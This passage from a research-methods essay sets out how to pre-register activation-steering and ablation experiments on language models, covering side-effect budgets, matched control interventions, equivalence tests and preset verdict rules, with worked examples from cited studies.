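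Researchers who can't obtain that many items should acknowledge that their test is too small to show that the loss is within budget, rather than widen the budget until the test can pass. The EMA expects the same of researchers running clinical trials, and calls choosing an arbitrary achievable margin bad practice. A team with 1,500 items can report that it ruled out a loss of 3 points, but if a loss of 2 points would undermine its conclusion, the team hasn't ruled out a loss that large.

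A continuous measure, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, can reduce the number of items needed because it often changes less erratically than the answer itself. This measure needs its own allowed loss, since the probability can fall without changing any answers.

### Choosing what to protect

Passing a budget is evidence only about the measures it protects. Raj's settings for the 3-point budget passed on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag when Raj chose them, but they caused the 10-point average fall on GSM8K. They also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.63% on average. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.06. Doses that were stronger relative to the length of the activations tended to raise perplexity more. An intervention can therefore do damage elsewhere even when its effect is specific, as comparisons with control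 vectors indicated it was here.

A budget should cover four kinds of measure. For the removal of heads that are supposed to pass on the user's opinion, they might be:

| Kind | Example | Damage it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Related ability | Agreeing with true statements | The model now disagrees with everything |
| Unrelated ability | Arithmetic, general knowledge | The model has become less capable |
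| Fluency | Share of broken replies, loss on ordinary text | The output is breaking down |
| Test kept out of tuning | Computer code, scored once after the settings are frozen | The settings suit only the tests used to choose them |

Fluency is the easiest thing to check, but checking it isn't enough. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* used only doses at which perplexity rose by at most 20% and the text did not become too repetitive. Even at these doses, steering one behaviour changed the other in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

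About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Researchers should therefore consider preventing the intervention from changing the length and detail of answers, especially if a language model scores the outcome and might favour longer answers.

The same study offers a way to forecast which behaviours an added vector *v* will change, using only text from the unmodified model. The researchers fitted a linear map *W* that predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the layer where they add the vector. For each behaviour, they also fitted a probe *r*, a direction in the later activations that indicates how strongly the text shows that behaviour. The forecast is the dot product of *Wv* and *r*, and a positive value means the behaviour should increase.

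The top tenth of forecasts had the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecasts do not give the size of an effect. A behaviour's average change when the researchers steered other behaviours was a better guide to size. Researchers can use both results to draw up a list of protected measures, which should include the behaviours with the largest forecasts and those that change under most interventions.

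The similarity between two steering vectors is a poor guide to how steering with one will affect the trait the other targets. It explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects, and it can't account for effects that depend on which of the two vectors is used. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

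In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour, most of them forms of steering, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their eleven measures of side effects make a useful checklist, covering fluency, relevance to the request, following exact instructions, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect.

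The methods ranked differently on different measures. A method's rank on refusing harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with its rank on most others. Yang and colleagues average the eleven measures to compare methods, but a budget should limit the loss on each one. An average loss of 5 points could mean 5 points on every measure, or 55 points on one and nothing on the rest.

They built the interventions with English data and also tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller model, the intended effect often persisted, but for 11 of the 13 methods compared, answers lost more relevance than they did in English. Researchers should therefore measure damage on the same kinds of prompt as the outcome, because finding no damage on English exam questions is weak evidence that there will be none in long Korean conversations.

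Side effects can also be improvements. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated tests, and that the gains on MMLU vanished or became losses when they reversed the vector. A side-effect budget limits only losses, so researchers who claim that an intervention changes *nothing* else need to show that the whole confidence interval lies within an equivalence range, from −*ε* to +*ε*.

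### Carrying a budget from a small model to a large one

Researchers will usually have measured side effects on small models first, and they may want to set the same limit on side effects for the large one. Neither the 67-behaviour study nor the comparison of 23 methods tests whether this works, but both give reasons for caution.

A small model may have little accuracy to lose. If it scores 27% on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, losing all its knowledge would lower its score by only about 2 points. Apart from sampling error, it would stay within a 3-point limit whatever the intervention did. A large model that scores 80% could lose 55 points. Yang and colleagues suspect that such floor effects hid damage in their 2-billion-parameter model, because its losses on different measures were less consistent than those of the 9-billion-parameter model.

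Side effects may also be more common in larger models. The 67-behaviour study found links in 1,124 of 3,432 tested pairs in a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, and in 1,676 of 3,432 in one with 12 billion. The smallest detectable effect was about the same in both, so better measurement does not explain the difference. Different doses might explain it, because the researchers set them separately for each model, according to how much steering its output could withstand. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

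The same loss in points can represent different amounts of damage. On a test with four options, a model that scores 40% loses a fifth of its above-chance accuracy if its score drops by 3 points, while a model that scores 80% loses only about a twentieth. The specification should state whether the allowed loss is measured in points or as a share of above-chance accuracy.

The allowed loss can stay the same for the large model if the reason for choosing it still applies. For example, the limit of 1% broken replies was based on the size of the predicted effect and the width of its tolerance band, so it applies to any model with the same starting agreement and prediction. The rest of the budget needs revising. Researchers should choose protected tests on which the large model scores well above chance, and recalculate the number of items using a cautious guess at its flip rate. They shouldn't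 assume a dose is safe for the large model because it was safe for the small one.

### Side effects that the explanation predicts

A budget can seem unfair when the explanation being tested is correct. If some attention heads pass on the user's opinion, removing them may also make the model agree less often with *true* statements, because the same signal made it more likely to agree with those too. Counting this loss against the budget would penalize an effect that follows from the explanation.

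Researchers can avoid this by listing the loss as a prediction. Suppose the unmodified model agrees with 95% of true statements, and the explanation implies that it will agree with 92% after the intervention, give or take 1 point. Researchers would then list agreement with true statements under the predicted outcomes instead of the budget. A fall to 92% would support the explanation, and no change or a fall to 80% would count against it.

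Guo and colleagues switched off a head in Llama 2-7B that mattered for computer code but hardly for Wikipedia text. A researcher who believed beforehand that the head was active mainly on code could have tested this by predicting a higher loss on code and limiting how much the loss could rise on Wikipedia text.

Researchers have to complete the list of expected side effects before the large run, or they could excuse any damage by saying that the explanation implied it. Each entry also has to follow from the explanation. If researchers expect a side effect only because of a forecast from the model's activations, its appearance supports the forecasting method but is not evidence about why the model agrees with its users. The measure of that side effect should stay in the budget.

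## Choosing control interventions

An intervention can stay within its side-effect budget and still work for the wrong reason. Suppose an explanation holds that a group of eight attention heads passes on the user's opinion, and removing them lowers a model's agreement with false statements by 20%. If removing eight other heads lowers agreement by 15%, the opinion signal can account for only a small part of the drop. Researchers therefore subtract the effect of a matched control:

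specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

Here the specific effect is only 5 points.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, sets three requirements for such a control. It should share everything that might produce the effect by itself, such as the size and place of the change. It should lack the causal feature. Researchers should also measure and report whatever they could not match, since no control matches the real intervention in every respect. The main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

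| Control | What it shares with the real intervention | What it lacks | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Code, prompts and scoring | Any change to the model | Faults in the code, chance variation |
| Random change of equal size | Size and place | A chosen direction or component | Effects of any change that large |
| Same procedure with shuffled labels | Data and fitting method as well | The link between the data and the behaviour | Effects of the procedure itself |
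| Change of equal disruption | Amount of disturbance to unrelated output | The causal feature | General damage |

Running the code at dose zero takes little effort, but it can't show that a higher dose changes the right thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a program that was supposed to switch off one attention head but instead zeroed part of the mixed output of all the heads in a layer. None of the five heads it ranked as most important were in the top five found by a corrected version.

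### Random changes of equal size

If the intervention adds a vector, the random control adds a random vector of the same length at the same layer. If the intervention removes heads, the random control removes the same number of other heads, preferably from the same layers, because heads in some layers may matter more for everything the model does.

Huang used both kinds of head control in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, on a task of repeating a word from earlier in the prompt. Huang chose the five most important heads on half the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for a random head and 0.051 for a random head from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads had as large an effect as the chosen five, with or without layer matching.

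Some studies make only one random draw, which is risky because a random direction can have an effect of its own. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model as it wrote stories. Their vector was meant to change the share of "social" events, which alter relations between characters. As a control, they used one random vector of the same length at right angles to the real one. With 100 stories per condition, the share of social events changed as follows at the two highest strengths, in percentage points:

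| Comparison | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector against no steering | −6.6 | −7.8 |
| Steering towards social events, against no steering | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Steering towards social events, against the random vector | +23.7 | +33.9 |
| Steering away from social events, against no steering | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Steering away from social events, against the random vector | −17.8 | −24.9 |

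The real vector both raised and lowered the share of social events whichever baseline is used, but the size of its effect depends on the baseline. If most directions lower that share at this strength, the random vector is the right baseline, and about a quarter of the real vector's downward effect is not specific to it. If the random vector happened to be unusual, subtracting its effect distorts both results.

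Testing more stories would not settle the question, because the 95% interval for the random vector's effect at strength 16 (−11.2 to −1.9 points) covers variation between stories but not between directions. If the effects of random directions have a standard deviation of 7 points, the average control effect has a standard error of 7 points with one direction, 1.6 with 20 and 0.7 with 100.

The effects of random controls can vary between models. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, found that random planes had little or no effect in five of six models but caused erratic changes in the sixth.

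### The same procedure with shuffled labels

A random direction is a weak control because, in a space with 5,000 dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the real vector, and few have anything to do with how the model represents text. A stricter control rebuilds the vector by the same procedure but with scrambled labels. If the real vector is the average difference between flattering and honest answers, researchers swap the two labels in each pair with probability one half before computing the average.

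Eftekharizadeh gave models prompts with a hint that an expert favoured a certain wrong answer. The hint often changed the model's answer, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the model also used the hint when it later explained that answer. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, erasing a direction that encoded the hint changed the probabilities of the explanation's next word. This change was only 0.28% as large as the change from altering the hint itself, but it was clearly larger than the change from erasing random directions. However, erasing directions fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect of erasing the hint direction. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that this share, including its margin of error, had to be below 50%, so the result failed.

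Shuffling also has a weakness. If the difference between the two answers is the same vector in every pair, swapping the answers in some pairs shortens or reverses the average difference but leaves it on the same line. After rescaling, the control is either the real vector or its opposite.

Real data are less extreme, but *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found the same problem in a vector that makes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model less sycophantic. About 25% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles), while none of the random vectors did. Only four of 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had cosines above 0.8. When a shuffled control has a larger effect than the real vector, it may therefore have kept much of the causal feature. Researchers should report these cosines,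 which they can calculate without running the model again.

### Changes that cause equal disruption

Vectors of equal length can do very different amounts of damage. In a pilot experiment, Jung and colleagues also steered a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters. At strength 16, steering in either direction ruined all 30 stories, while a random vector of the same length ruined none. The share of social events fell by 24 points in both directions because the ruined stories contained no events. A researcher who had steered only away from social events would have seen a large effect that the random control did not reproduce, even though damage caused all of it.

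*SteerCheck* addresses this by matching disruption instead of length. It measures disruption by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before the intervention (*p*) and after it (*q*):

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If two words were equally likely and the intervention makes them 71% and 29% likely, the divergence is about 0.10. For small interventions, the divergence grows with the square of the vector's length, so a random vector that causes a divergence of 0.025 must be twice as long to reach 0.10.

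The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose prompts unrelated to the behaviour, the number of tokens to examine and a target divergence. Luo and colleagues used 16 tokens and a target range of 0.09 to 0.11.
2. Find the dose that reaches the target for the real vector and for each control, using only those prompts.
3. Record each vector's cosine with the real one and plot its effect against the cosine.
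4. Report how much of the real direction the shuffled controls keep.
5. Test the parts of the claim separately, such as whether the effect beats the controls and whether reversing the vector reverses it.
6. Before drawing a negative conclusion, add directions with a known link to the behaviour and check that the test detects them.

The second step is the essential one because it stops researchers from choosing a dose that favours the real vector. In the Qwen model, the real vector changed the sycophancy score by 4.23 units. Random directions that caused equal disruption changed it by 1.12 units on average, 26.5% as much, and none of the 320 matched the real vector. Four shuffled vectors did better than the real vector, so its average effect narrowly missed the preset 1% significance threshold for that control.

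### Raj's comparison of the three controls

Raj, whose side-effect budgets left 109 different steering settings across four models, tested each against random, shuffled and disruption-matched vectors, with 20 draws of each. For the last control, Raj used 48 prompts about other behaviours and accepted a random vector if its KL divergence was within 10% of the real vector's. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average:

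| Control | Average gain from the control | Settings in which the real vector beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, same disruption | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The averages near zero are weaker evidence than they look, because a random or shuffled vector is as likely to point towards a behaviour as away from it, so gains and losses tend to cancel out. Raj also averaged over steering towards and away from each behaviour, which would cancel much of any general drift in the scores.

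The last column is better evidence because it compares the real vector with the strongest controls. If the real vector were just another draw, it would pass this comparison less than 10% of the time. It passed in most settings, though in Llama 3.1 it beat the shuffled vectors in only 17 of 32. Shuffled vectors were the hardest control to beat overall, perhaps because they often resemble the real one, although Raj considers disruption matching a stronger control. These controls test for different faults, so a specification should include more than one.

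### Controls for training runs

When the intervention changes the training data, the control equivalent to a random vector is an edit to the same number of tokens elsewhere. If researchers add snippets in which a sequence of random tokens appears twice, the control could add snippets of the same length whose second half doesn't repeat the first. If they filter out medical text, the control could remove the same number of tokens from text on other subjects. Those tokens should also be about as hard to predict as the medical ones, because removing a thousand common words takes away less information than removing a thousand technical terms.

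The amount of data also needs to match. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (2026) describes an effect that appeared in two experiments, one with 20 random seeds and a *p*-value below 0.00001. A size-matched control showed that the effect came from a difference in sample size, which running more seeds could not have revealed.

For a new optimizer, the first control is an equally well-tuned baseline, with the same number of trial runs for each, since a poorly tuned baseline can make the new optimizer look twice as fast. The second control is to run the same optimizer on different data. If it supposedly learns faster because ordinary text contains many rare words, its advantage should shrink on text without them. If the advantage doesn't shrink, that explanation is wrong, though the optimizer may still be better.

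Training controls sometimes work almost as well as the real intervention. In one form of reinforcement learning, a model answers mathematics problems and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 29.1 points, while giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4. Only 7.7 points can therefore be attributed to the rewards being correct, rather than the full 29.1 that a comparison with the untrained model would suggest.

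Researchers still dispute why the control succeeded. One possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test, since it could often complete MATH-500 problems from their first 60%. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a fresh benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards had little effect on a Llama model or even harmed it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found small gains on another uncontaminated test, and they came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. These gains may come from learning the answer format.

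### Writing the control into the prediction

The specification should give the expected difference between the real and control effects, the number of draws and the verdict if the control also works. For the removal of one group of heads, it could say:

- Removing the group will lower agreement by 18% to 22%.
- The researchers will remove 199 control groups, one at a time. Each will have the same number of heads from the same layers and cause a KL divergence on unrelated prompts within 10% of the real group's.
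- The controls will lower agreement by less than 4% on average, so the difference will be at least 14 points.
- At most one control will lower agreement as much as the real removal does.
- If the controls lower agreement by 4% or more on average, the result will not count as support for the explanation, however large the difference.

The number of draws limits how strong the evidence can be. If *k* of *B* controls do at least as well as the real intervention, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1), which is 0.01 for one control out of 199. With Raj's 20 draws, the *p*-value can't be lower than 0.048, and Raj treats those comparisons as descriptive. Luo and colleagues started with 100 draws for each of three controls. After correction for three comparisons, the smallest possible *p*-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no result could have passed their 1% threshold. They then increased the number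 of draws to 320.

The last line of the example follows *Prune to Probe* (2026), which rejects a result if random interventions move the outcome substantially, even when the real one moves it much further. The reasoning is that a model so sensitive to any disturbance is poorly suited to testing for a specific effect. Eftekharizadeh's rule is more lenient and allows the control to reproduce up to half of the effect. If the real removal lowers agreement by 20% and the controls lower it by 8%, the controls exceed the 4% limit but reproduce only 40% of the effect, which could pass the lenient rule. Researchers who chose a rule after seeing the results could report either verdict.

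A test is also useless if no intervention can pass it. To check that theirs could be passed, Luo and colleagues ran it on a vector that switches the output from English to French, and the vector passed in both models they tried. A specification can include such a case as a validity check.

### Matching the control again on the large model

A control that matched the real intervention in a small model may not match it in a large one. Even models of similar size can respond very differently. Jung and colleagues set the steering strength for both OLMo and Gemma as a multiple of how much each model's activations normally vary along the vector. A strength of 16 ruined every steered Gemma story but left 59 of 60 steered OLMo stories intact.

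A control vector of the same length as the real vector can still change the activations by a different amount. Eftekharizadeh erased directions, which removes only the part of an activation that lies along the vector. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the random controls removed about 1.9 times as much as the real vector, and in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the controls removed 1.5 to 3.5 times as much.

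Researchers should therefore apply the same matching rule to the large model but search for new doses. They should fix the unrelated prompts, the tolerance and the search procedure before the search, and finish the search before they look at the outcome. The specification should also state how many failed matches are acceptable. Raj could match 99% or more of the random vectors in three models but only 82% in Mistral, and the vectors that can be matched may not be typical.

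Training controls also need a new run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter model the same answers and the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed. If researchers can do only one control run at full size, they can do many smaller ones to estimate how much controls vary, and widen the tolerance band accordingly. The estimate may be wrong for the large model, but it is better than assuming no variation.

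### What other mechanisms could pass

Beating every control shows that the effect depends on something particular to the intervention, but it doesn't rule out mechanisms other than the proposed one, as Raj acknowledges. For example, Huang's five heads easily beat random heads on the copying task, but a larger rerun gave no clear evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then tested the same vectors with the letters reassigned, so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The vectors still favoured the original letters, by 3.0 units after subtracting the effect of random vectors. The effect on the intended meanings was −0.3. Much of the apparent control over a moral judgement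 was therefore a preference for a letter. On another set of questions about social behaviour, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter.

Luo and colleagues found another rival explanation for the effect of their vectors against sycophancy. Steering improved the score in all four comparisons when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the vectors may have made the model oppose users in general.

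Researchers can test rival explanations by keeping the intervention the same and changing the input. If a group of attention heads passes on the user's opinion, removing the group should hardly affect agreement with the same false statements when the prompt contains no opinion. If agreement falls as much as it does when the prompt contains one, the heads probably promote the answer "agree" regardless of the user's opinion.

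## Deciding in advance what a partial effect counts as

An intervention can beat its matched controls, stay within its side-effect budget and still have a much smaller effect than the explanation predicted. Researchers therefore need to write down, before the run, how they will interpret an effect of each size.

### Five verdicts from two bands

Suppose an explanation predicts that an intervention will cut a large model's agreement with false statements by 40%. The researchers set two ranges. The tolerance band runs from 30% to 50%. The null band, the range around zero in which they will treat the effect as absent, runs from −10% to 10%, where a negative cut means that agreement rose. After the run, they compare the confidence interval for the measured cut with both bands:

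| Verdict | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | The whole interval lies in the tolerance band | 32% to 44% |
| Real but too small | The whole interval lies between the two bands | 12% to 24% |
| Absent | The whole interval lies in the null band | −4% to 6% |
| Inconclusive | The interval crosses the edge of a band | 8% to 46% |
| Unscoreable | A validity check failed | Any interval |

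The interval from 8% to 46% is consistent with an absent effect, an effect that is too small, and an effect of the predicted size. A rule that used only the midpoint, 27%, would have classified the effect as too small. A directional test would have counted it as a success because the interval excludes zero.

The specification should also cover cuts above 50% and rises of more than 10%, both of which count against the prediction. An interval from −2% to 14% is inconclusive about whether the effect is absent or small, but it rules out the whole tolerance band of 30% to 50%. The specification should therefore state that the prediction has failed whenever the interval lies entirely outside the tolerance band.

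This rule settles the earlier case of a 9% cut in the large model's agreement. With sampling error, the interval is about 6% to 12%, which crosses the edge of the null band. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the effect is absent or too small, but the prediction of a 40% cut has failed.

An inconclusive result needs more data, but an unscoreable one needs a better instrument or a cleaner intervention, because more data from a faulty measurement would not help. Researchers must also choose the validity checks beforehand, or they could find a reason to discard any result they disliked.

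### How to show that an effect is absent

Researchers often conclude from a statistically nonsignificant result that there is no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of these claims rested on a nonsignificant result. The study may only have been too small to detect the effect.

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can rule out effects above a chosen size. The smallest effect of interest is the smallest one that would still matter to the researchers, and it sets the edges of the null band. An equivalence test then consists of two one-sided tests, one against each edge:

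*t*₁ = (effect + Δ)/SE and *t*₂ = (effect − Δ)/SE

Here Δ is the smallest effect of interest and SE is the standard error. For the interval from −4% to 6%, the effect is 1% and the standard error is about 2.55, so with Δ = 10, *t*₁ is 4.3 and *t*₂ is −3.5. In a large sample, *t*₁ must be above 1.645 and *t*₂ below −1.645, so both tests pass and the researchers can reject cuts and rises of more than 10%.

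The two tests together give the same answer as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies inside the null band. Each test has a 5% error rate, and running two tests requires no correction because both have to pass.

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, shows how the verdict depends on sample size. In its example, researchers make one group of people tired and want to show that this changes their mood by no more than half a point on the rating scale. The tired group scores 0.32 points lower. With 15 people per group, the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 per group and the same difference, the interval runs from −0.50 to −0.14, just inside the limits. The difference is then statistically significant but too small to matter. The rules in the table count such a result as absent. Because "absent" does not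 mean zero, researchers should report the null band with the verdict.

An equivalence test can establish only that an effect is negligible. Showing that an effect is large enough to matter requires the whole interval to lie beyond the edge of the null band. Some researchers instead conclude that an effect matters if it differs significantly from zero and fails the equivalence test. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, show why this is wrong. The interval from 8% to 46% meets both conditions, yet it includes cuts of 8% and 9%, which are inside the null band.

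The procedure uses a 90% interval to conclude that an effect is negligible and a 95% interval to conclude that it is larger. The second conclusion needs a stricter interval because a negligible effect could wrongly appear to be above or below the range that counts as negligible, which gives two chances of error. Researchers can also use 95% intervals throughout, which makes it slightly harder to conclude that an effect is "absent".

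Isager and Fitzgerald also give an example in which each verdict has a consequence. A company tests a sales tactic and decides that a change of less than $10,000 in a branch's monthly sales is negligible. It will ban the tactic if sales fall by more than that, require it if they rise by more, let branches choose if the change is negligible, and continue the experiment if the result is inconclusive. Researchers can do the same for a transfer test, for example by stating that they will stop citing the explanation for large models if the effect is absent.

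### Where the edges of the null band come from

The best source for the threshold is the explanation being tested. Lakens's chapter describes a study of 22 women that tested whether their faces become redder during the fertile phase of the menstrual cycle, as a signal to men. Redness did increase, but by less than men can see. The theory required a visible signal, so the increase counted against it despite being statistically significant.

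Similarly, an explanation that attributes much of a model's agreement to one group of heads implies that removing the group will have more than a trivial effect. Matched controls give a second lower limit on the size of effect that counts as real. If removing random heads often cuts agreement by 6%, a null band of ±5% is too narrow, because the effect of a random removal would often fall outside it.

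Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no theoretical or practical basis for setting a limit can use the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. With 100 people in each of two groups, that is about 0.4 standard deviations. This conflicts with the European Medicines Agency's view that choosing a margin because it is achievable is bad practice. Lakens accepts that testing against such a limit can only rule out larger effects, and that smaller ones might still matter. This approach is reasonable for exploratory research, but a transfer test starts from an explanation that should imply something about the effect's size.

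### What three runs can resolve

When the intervention changes the training data or procedure, the random seed also affects the outcome. Suppose researchers train three models with the change and three without it, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

2 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 1.63 points

With six runs and two averages to estimate, there are four degrees of freedom, for which the 95% multiplier is 2.776. The interval therefore extends about 4.5 points on each side of the measured difference. With other numbers of seeds, it would be:

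| Seeds per group | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±8.6 points |
| 3 | ±4.5 points |
| 5 | ±2.9 points |
| 10 | ±1.9 points |

With three seeds and this much scatter, researchers using a null band of ±3 points could not classify an effect as "absent" even if the two averages were identical. A tolerance band from 30 to 50 would be wide enough, but the measured effect would have to lie between 34.5 and 45.5 to count as predicted. A true effect of 32 is inside the band but would usually give an inconclusive result. Researchers should do this calculation before they choose the bands. Testing each model on more questions would not help much, because it doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

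Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the true value is 2 points, the estimate from two groups of three will usually fall between 0.7 and 3.3, so the interval could be as narrow as ±1.6 points or as wide as ±7.6.

When researchers have only one full-size run with the change and one without, they have to estimate the standard deviation from smaller models. If the standard deviation were known to be 2 points, the interval would be ±5.5 points. An estimate from smaller models is less certain, so the interval should be wider.

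### A rule that a model learned and then lost

Li and Sreedhar (2026) set verdict rules of this kind for *Natural Ungrokking*, a study of what small models forget. *Grokking* is a network's delayed jump from getting only its training examples right to handling new ones. They studied a reversal in which a model learns a rule and later stops following it, in the same training run and with no change in the data.

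They trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it followed the rule that a girl's name calls for "she". After "Sue cried because", the model had to give "she" a higher probability than "he". This is a conflict item, because "he" is more common in the training text overall. In an agreement item, such as "Tom cried because", the name calls for the more common pronoun.

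By step 925, the model got 94% of new conflict items right. By step 3,500 it got almost none right, though it still solved the agreement items and the training text still contained examples of the rule. The change was not visible in the loss. The model kept the rule in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories with many more examples of the rule, and in none of the nine runs on web text.

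Li and Sreedhar explain the loss as a competition between patterns. A rule survives if the training text supports it often enough. Otherwise, a more common pattern displaces it, in this case the general preference for "he". Their internal measure was the contrast margin, the average of log *p*(she) − log *p*(he) after girls' names. At the end of training, the margin averaged between 2.4 and 3.7 in the three groups of TinyStories runs and between −0.85 and −0.07 in the three groups of web runs. In the two web runs where the measurement was valid, the margin crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy.

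They had fixed the verdicts for a single run in advance, using its accuracy on conflict items:

- *Unstable*: accuracy still varied by 0.2 or more near the end of training.
- *Recovered*: it ended at 0.8 or above.
- *Displaced*: it had reached 0.8 but ended at 0.6 or below.
- *Partial*: it had reached 0.8 and ended between 0.6 and 0.8.
- *Never*: it had not reached 0.8 at any checkpoint.

A verdict counted only if the model still solved the agreement items. A claim about a group of three runs required the same behaviour in at least two of them. If each run had a one in ten chance of showing that behaviour by luck, a group would meet this rule by luck about 3% of the time. Li and Sreedhar also did not allow themselves to add seeds after reading a verdict, since a researcher who could keep adding runs until two agreed would nearly always succeed.

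### Removing a rule in graded steps

To test the explanation, Li and Sreedhar edited the TinyStories training text, changing "she" to "he" after girls' names in a chosen share of cases and leaving everything else alone. Changing 44% of cases left about as much evidence for the rule as against it, and did not displace the rule in any of the three runs. Changing every case destroyed the rule in all three runs, and the margin fell from 3.68 to −2.99.

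Another dose, 64.5%, destroyed the rule in all three runs, as predicted. But in two of the runs the model also got worse at choosing between "a" and "an", which the edit should not have affected. A validity check fixed beforehand made this result unscoreable, so it did not count as a success.

They then repeated the experiment with the rule that "an" comes before a vowel sound. This time they changed "an" to "a" before words starting with a vowel. TinyStories contains *S* = 485,862 cases that support the rule and *C* = 20,731 that contradict it. Each edit turns a supporting case into a contradicting one, so after editing a share *p* of the supporting cases, the ratio of support to contradiction is (1 − *p*)*S*/(*C* + *pS*):

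| Share edited | Support ÷ contradiction | Average accuracy on conflict items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.667 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

Six unrelated averages would fall in this order by chance one time in 720. Accuracy on the pronoun rule and two other unrelated rules stayed within 0.05 of its starting value at every dose. These results are strong evidence that the supporting examples cause the model to keep the rule.

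The intermediate values are less reliable. Most runs at doses from 0.5 to 0.9 counted as unstable because their accuracy was still changing when training stopped, so a longer run might have given a different partial effect at the same dose.

Li and Sreedhar made five predictions about this experiment, and two failed. They had expected the rule to survive at a dose of 0.5, with an accuracy of at least 0.8 in two of three runs, but the runs ended at 0.76, 0.69 and 0.55. They had also expected the model to start failing the agreement items at the highest dose, which would have made those results unscoreable, but it never did. Although this made the experiment more informative, they still counted the prediction as a failure.

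### An internal measure that recovered without the behaviour

If a lack of support destroys the pronoun rule, adding support should restore it. Li and Sreedhar added supporting sentences to the web text, with "she" following girls' names and "he" following boys' names. A dose of 1 matched the density of supporting examples in TinyStories, and they also tried doses of 0.01, 0.1 and 3. They predicted that doses of 1 and 3 would restore the rule and that a dose of 1 would make the margin positive.

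The rule did not recover at any dose. At a dose of 1, one of the three runs got 92% of the conflict items right, but it failed the check on agreement items, so the model had probably just shifted towards "she" in general. Without that check, this run would have looked like a success.

As predicted, the margin averaged 0.16 at a dose of 1, which means the model favours "she" over "he" by odds of about 1.2 to 1. In models that kept the rule, the margin was 2.4 to 3.7, which corresponds to odds of between 11 and 40 to 1. The attention head that mattered most for the margin also partly re-formed, since removing it lowered the margin by about twice as much as in models without the added sentences.

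The added sentences raised the margin by an estimated 0.68, with a rough interval of 0.01 to 1.35, calculated from the margins of the individual runs with the same formula as for the three seeds above. The margin would have had to rise by 2.9 to 4.2 to reach the level of the models that kept the rule. The effect on the internal measure was therefore probably real but clearly too small. At a dose of 3, the margin was negative again, though no run at that dose passed the validity check for the measurement.

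The prediction "the margin turns positive" specified only a direction, so a margin of 0.16 satisfied it. If Li and Sreedhar had instead predicted a margin of at least 2, they would have recorded a failure. They avoided a misleading conclusion because they had made accuracy the test of recovery and had specified in advance what result would refute the main claim of this part of the study. The claim would be refuted if fewer than two of three runs recovered at each of the two highest doses, which is what happened. A researcher who hadn't chosen a test of recovery in advance could have reported the positive margin as evidence that the rule was coming back.

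### The same pattern in larger models

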